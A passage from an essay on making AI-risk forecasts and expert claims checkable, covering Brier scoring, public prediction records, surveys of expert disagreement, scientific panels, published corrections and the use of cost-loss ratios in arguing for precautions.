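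| Solution of a Millennium Prize Problem | Yes | 0%: 1.00 | 5%: 0.90 |
| **Brier score, mathematics** | | **1.00** | **0.58** |

The sceptic used careful wording but still forecast badly, with a score of 0.58, far worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by answering 50% to everything. But the sceptic's description of the models of October 2025 is still accurate, and the sceptic can see exactly which forecast to revise. Someone who had said "cannot" would have to give up the whole position or redefine "original".

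If the number of developers did fall by a fifth, the columnist's flat claim would score better on that question than the careful version, 0 against 0.90. Its expected score is better only if the true chance of such a fall is above about 53%. In practice, if AI passed the test and nobody lost a job, the columnist could still claim to have been right by saying that "replace" had only meant being able to do the work.

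### What a community can do

Claims are easier to judge when somebody keeps them in one place. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes predictions in an annual survey of AI and later grades them. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), which announces the ninth edition, mentions three past predictions, all of them correct. Such examples show little about accuracy unless readers can also see any misses, so a record should list every prediction with its original wording and date. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027* is a better model in this respect, because readers can see where the scenario was wrong. A community can also invite its critics to forecast the same questions, which is the only fair way to compare their scores.

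A field should also report how widely its members disagree. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts whether "catastrophic risks from AI are overstated", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average answer was 3.13, close to neutral, but AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or about ten people, most of them from a single fellowship. If they had made up half, the overall average would have been about 2.5. Only a tenth of the experts who received the survey answered it. An average over such a sample mainly reflects whom the survey reached, so the results for each group are more useful.

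Experts should write down their own probabilities before discussing them. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend this because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. The swine flu advisers of 1976 never compared their probabilities.

It also helps to agree who speaks for a field. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, and the disclaimer in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a broad consensus in which no member need endorse every point. Bengio and colleagues make their chair ultimately responsible for the text. Outsiders can then tell a field's agreed position from one member's opinion, which they couldn't do with the warnings of 2023 and 2026 on X and in open letters. But the UN panel is slow by the standards of AI. Its members wrote the first report in about six weeks, and at the launch in July one of them said that the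 report's numbers, which ran through May, already felt dated, according to a United Nations transcript. The next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027. No panel can stop individuals from speaking for themselves, and it shouldn't try, since lone dissenters are sometimes right.

A correction should reach the people who heard the error. On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated the results of recent AI models by up to a quarter. It replaced the figures and published a note that explained the mistake and compared the old and new results for every model. By contrast, the IPCC's statement of regret about its Himalayan glacier error didn't mention the wrong date. Caveats should be easy to see too. The newsletter Understanding AI found that METR's chart showed the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 only to readers who moved the cursor over the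 dot, though METR's staff were also warning on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

### Objections

Some campaigners on AI risk think hedged claims don't lead to political action. They argue that urgent action needs the plain language of everyday politics, and that overconfidence damages credibility only with technical people, who matter less now than voters and officials. Some evidence supports them, including the experiments in which confident advisers and dramatic projections persuaded people, at least at first.

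Officials remember flat claims. Krishnan was angry about *AI 2027*, and Cameron blamed Iraq for the public's distrust in 2013. A flat claim may win one vote but damage the credibility of colleagues who never made it. A checkable claim can still be forceful. Hubinger's plain probability estimate of more than 10% alarmed more people than most slogans do. The urgency belongs in the advice, where "do not wait" is clear and doesn't misstate the odds.

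An expert should hedge only what is uncertain. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) complains that IPCC statements mostly express middling certainty, with the highest and lowest categories never reaching 8% of the total. Some of that caution may be unnecessary, since Mastrandrea and colleagues allow authors to state findings as facts, without a qualifier, when the evidence is overwhelming.

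Another complaint is that journalists drop the caveats anyway, and they often do. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. eWeek ran the headline *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, although the article's first sentence got the point right. Bengio's sentence was easy to shorten because it gave no probability, and many technologies cannot be guaranteed safe.

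Speakers can make a caveat harder to remove by building it into the claim. A reporter can easily drop the last four words of "AI can't do this, at least for now", but it is harder to cut the caveat from "Claude Opus 4.6 failed". Wilson advises language researchers to explain what they mean by words like "reason" and to describe the benchmark behind a claim, which gives reporters specific details to print. Experts can also write the short version themselves, though the summary of the Reactor Safety Study shows that this needs care. A speaker who has published the full claim can point back to it, as the AI Futures Project did after the headlines about its later dates.

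If researchers say there is a 5% chance of a disaster, opponents will say that even the researchers think there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both figures from the start, because people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving. The better defence is to state the cost-loss ratio, which is the probability above which a precaution is worth its cost. If the ratio is 2%, an opponent who quotes the 5% has accepted a number that already justifies the precaution, and has to argue about its cost instead. If the ratio is 20%, the opponent is right to use the number, and the researchers should not have asked for the precaution.
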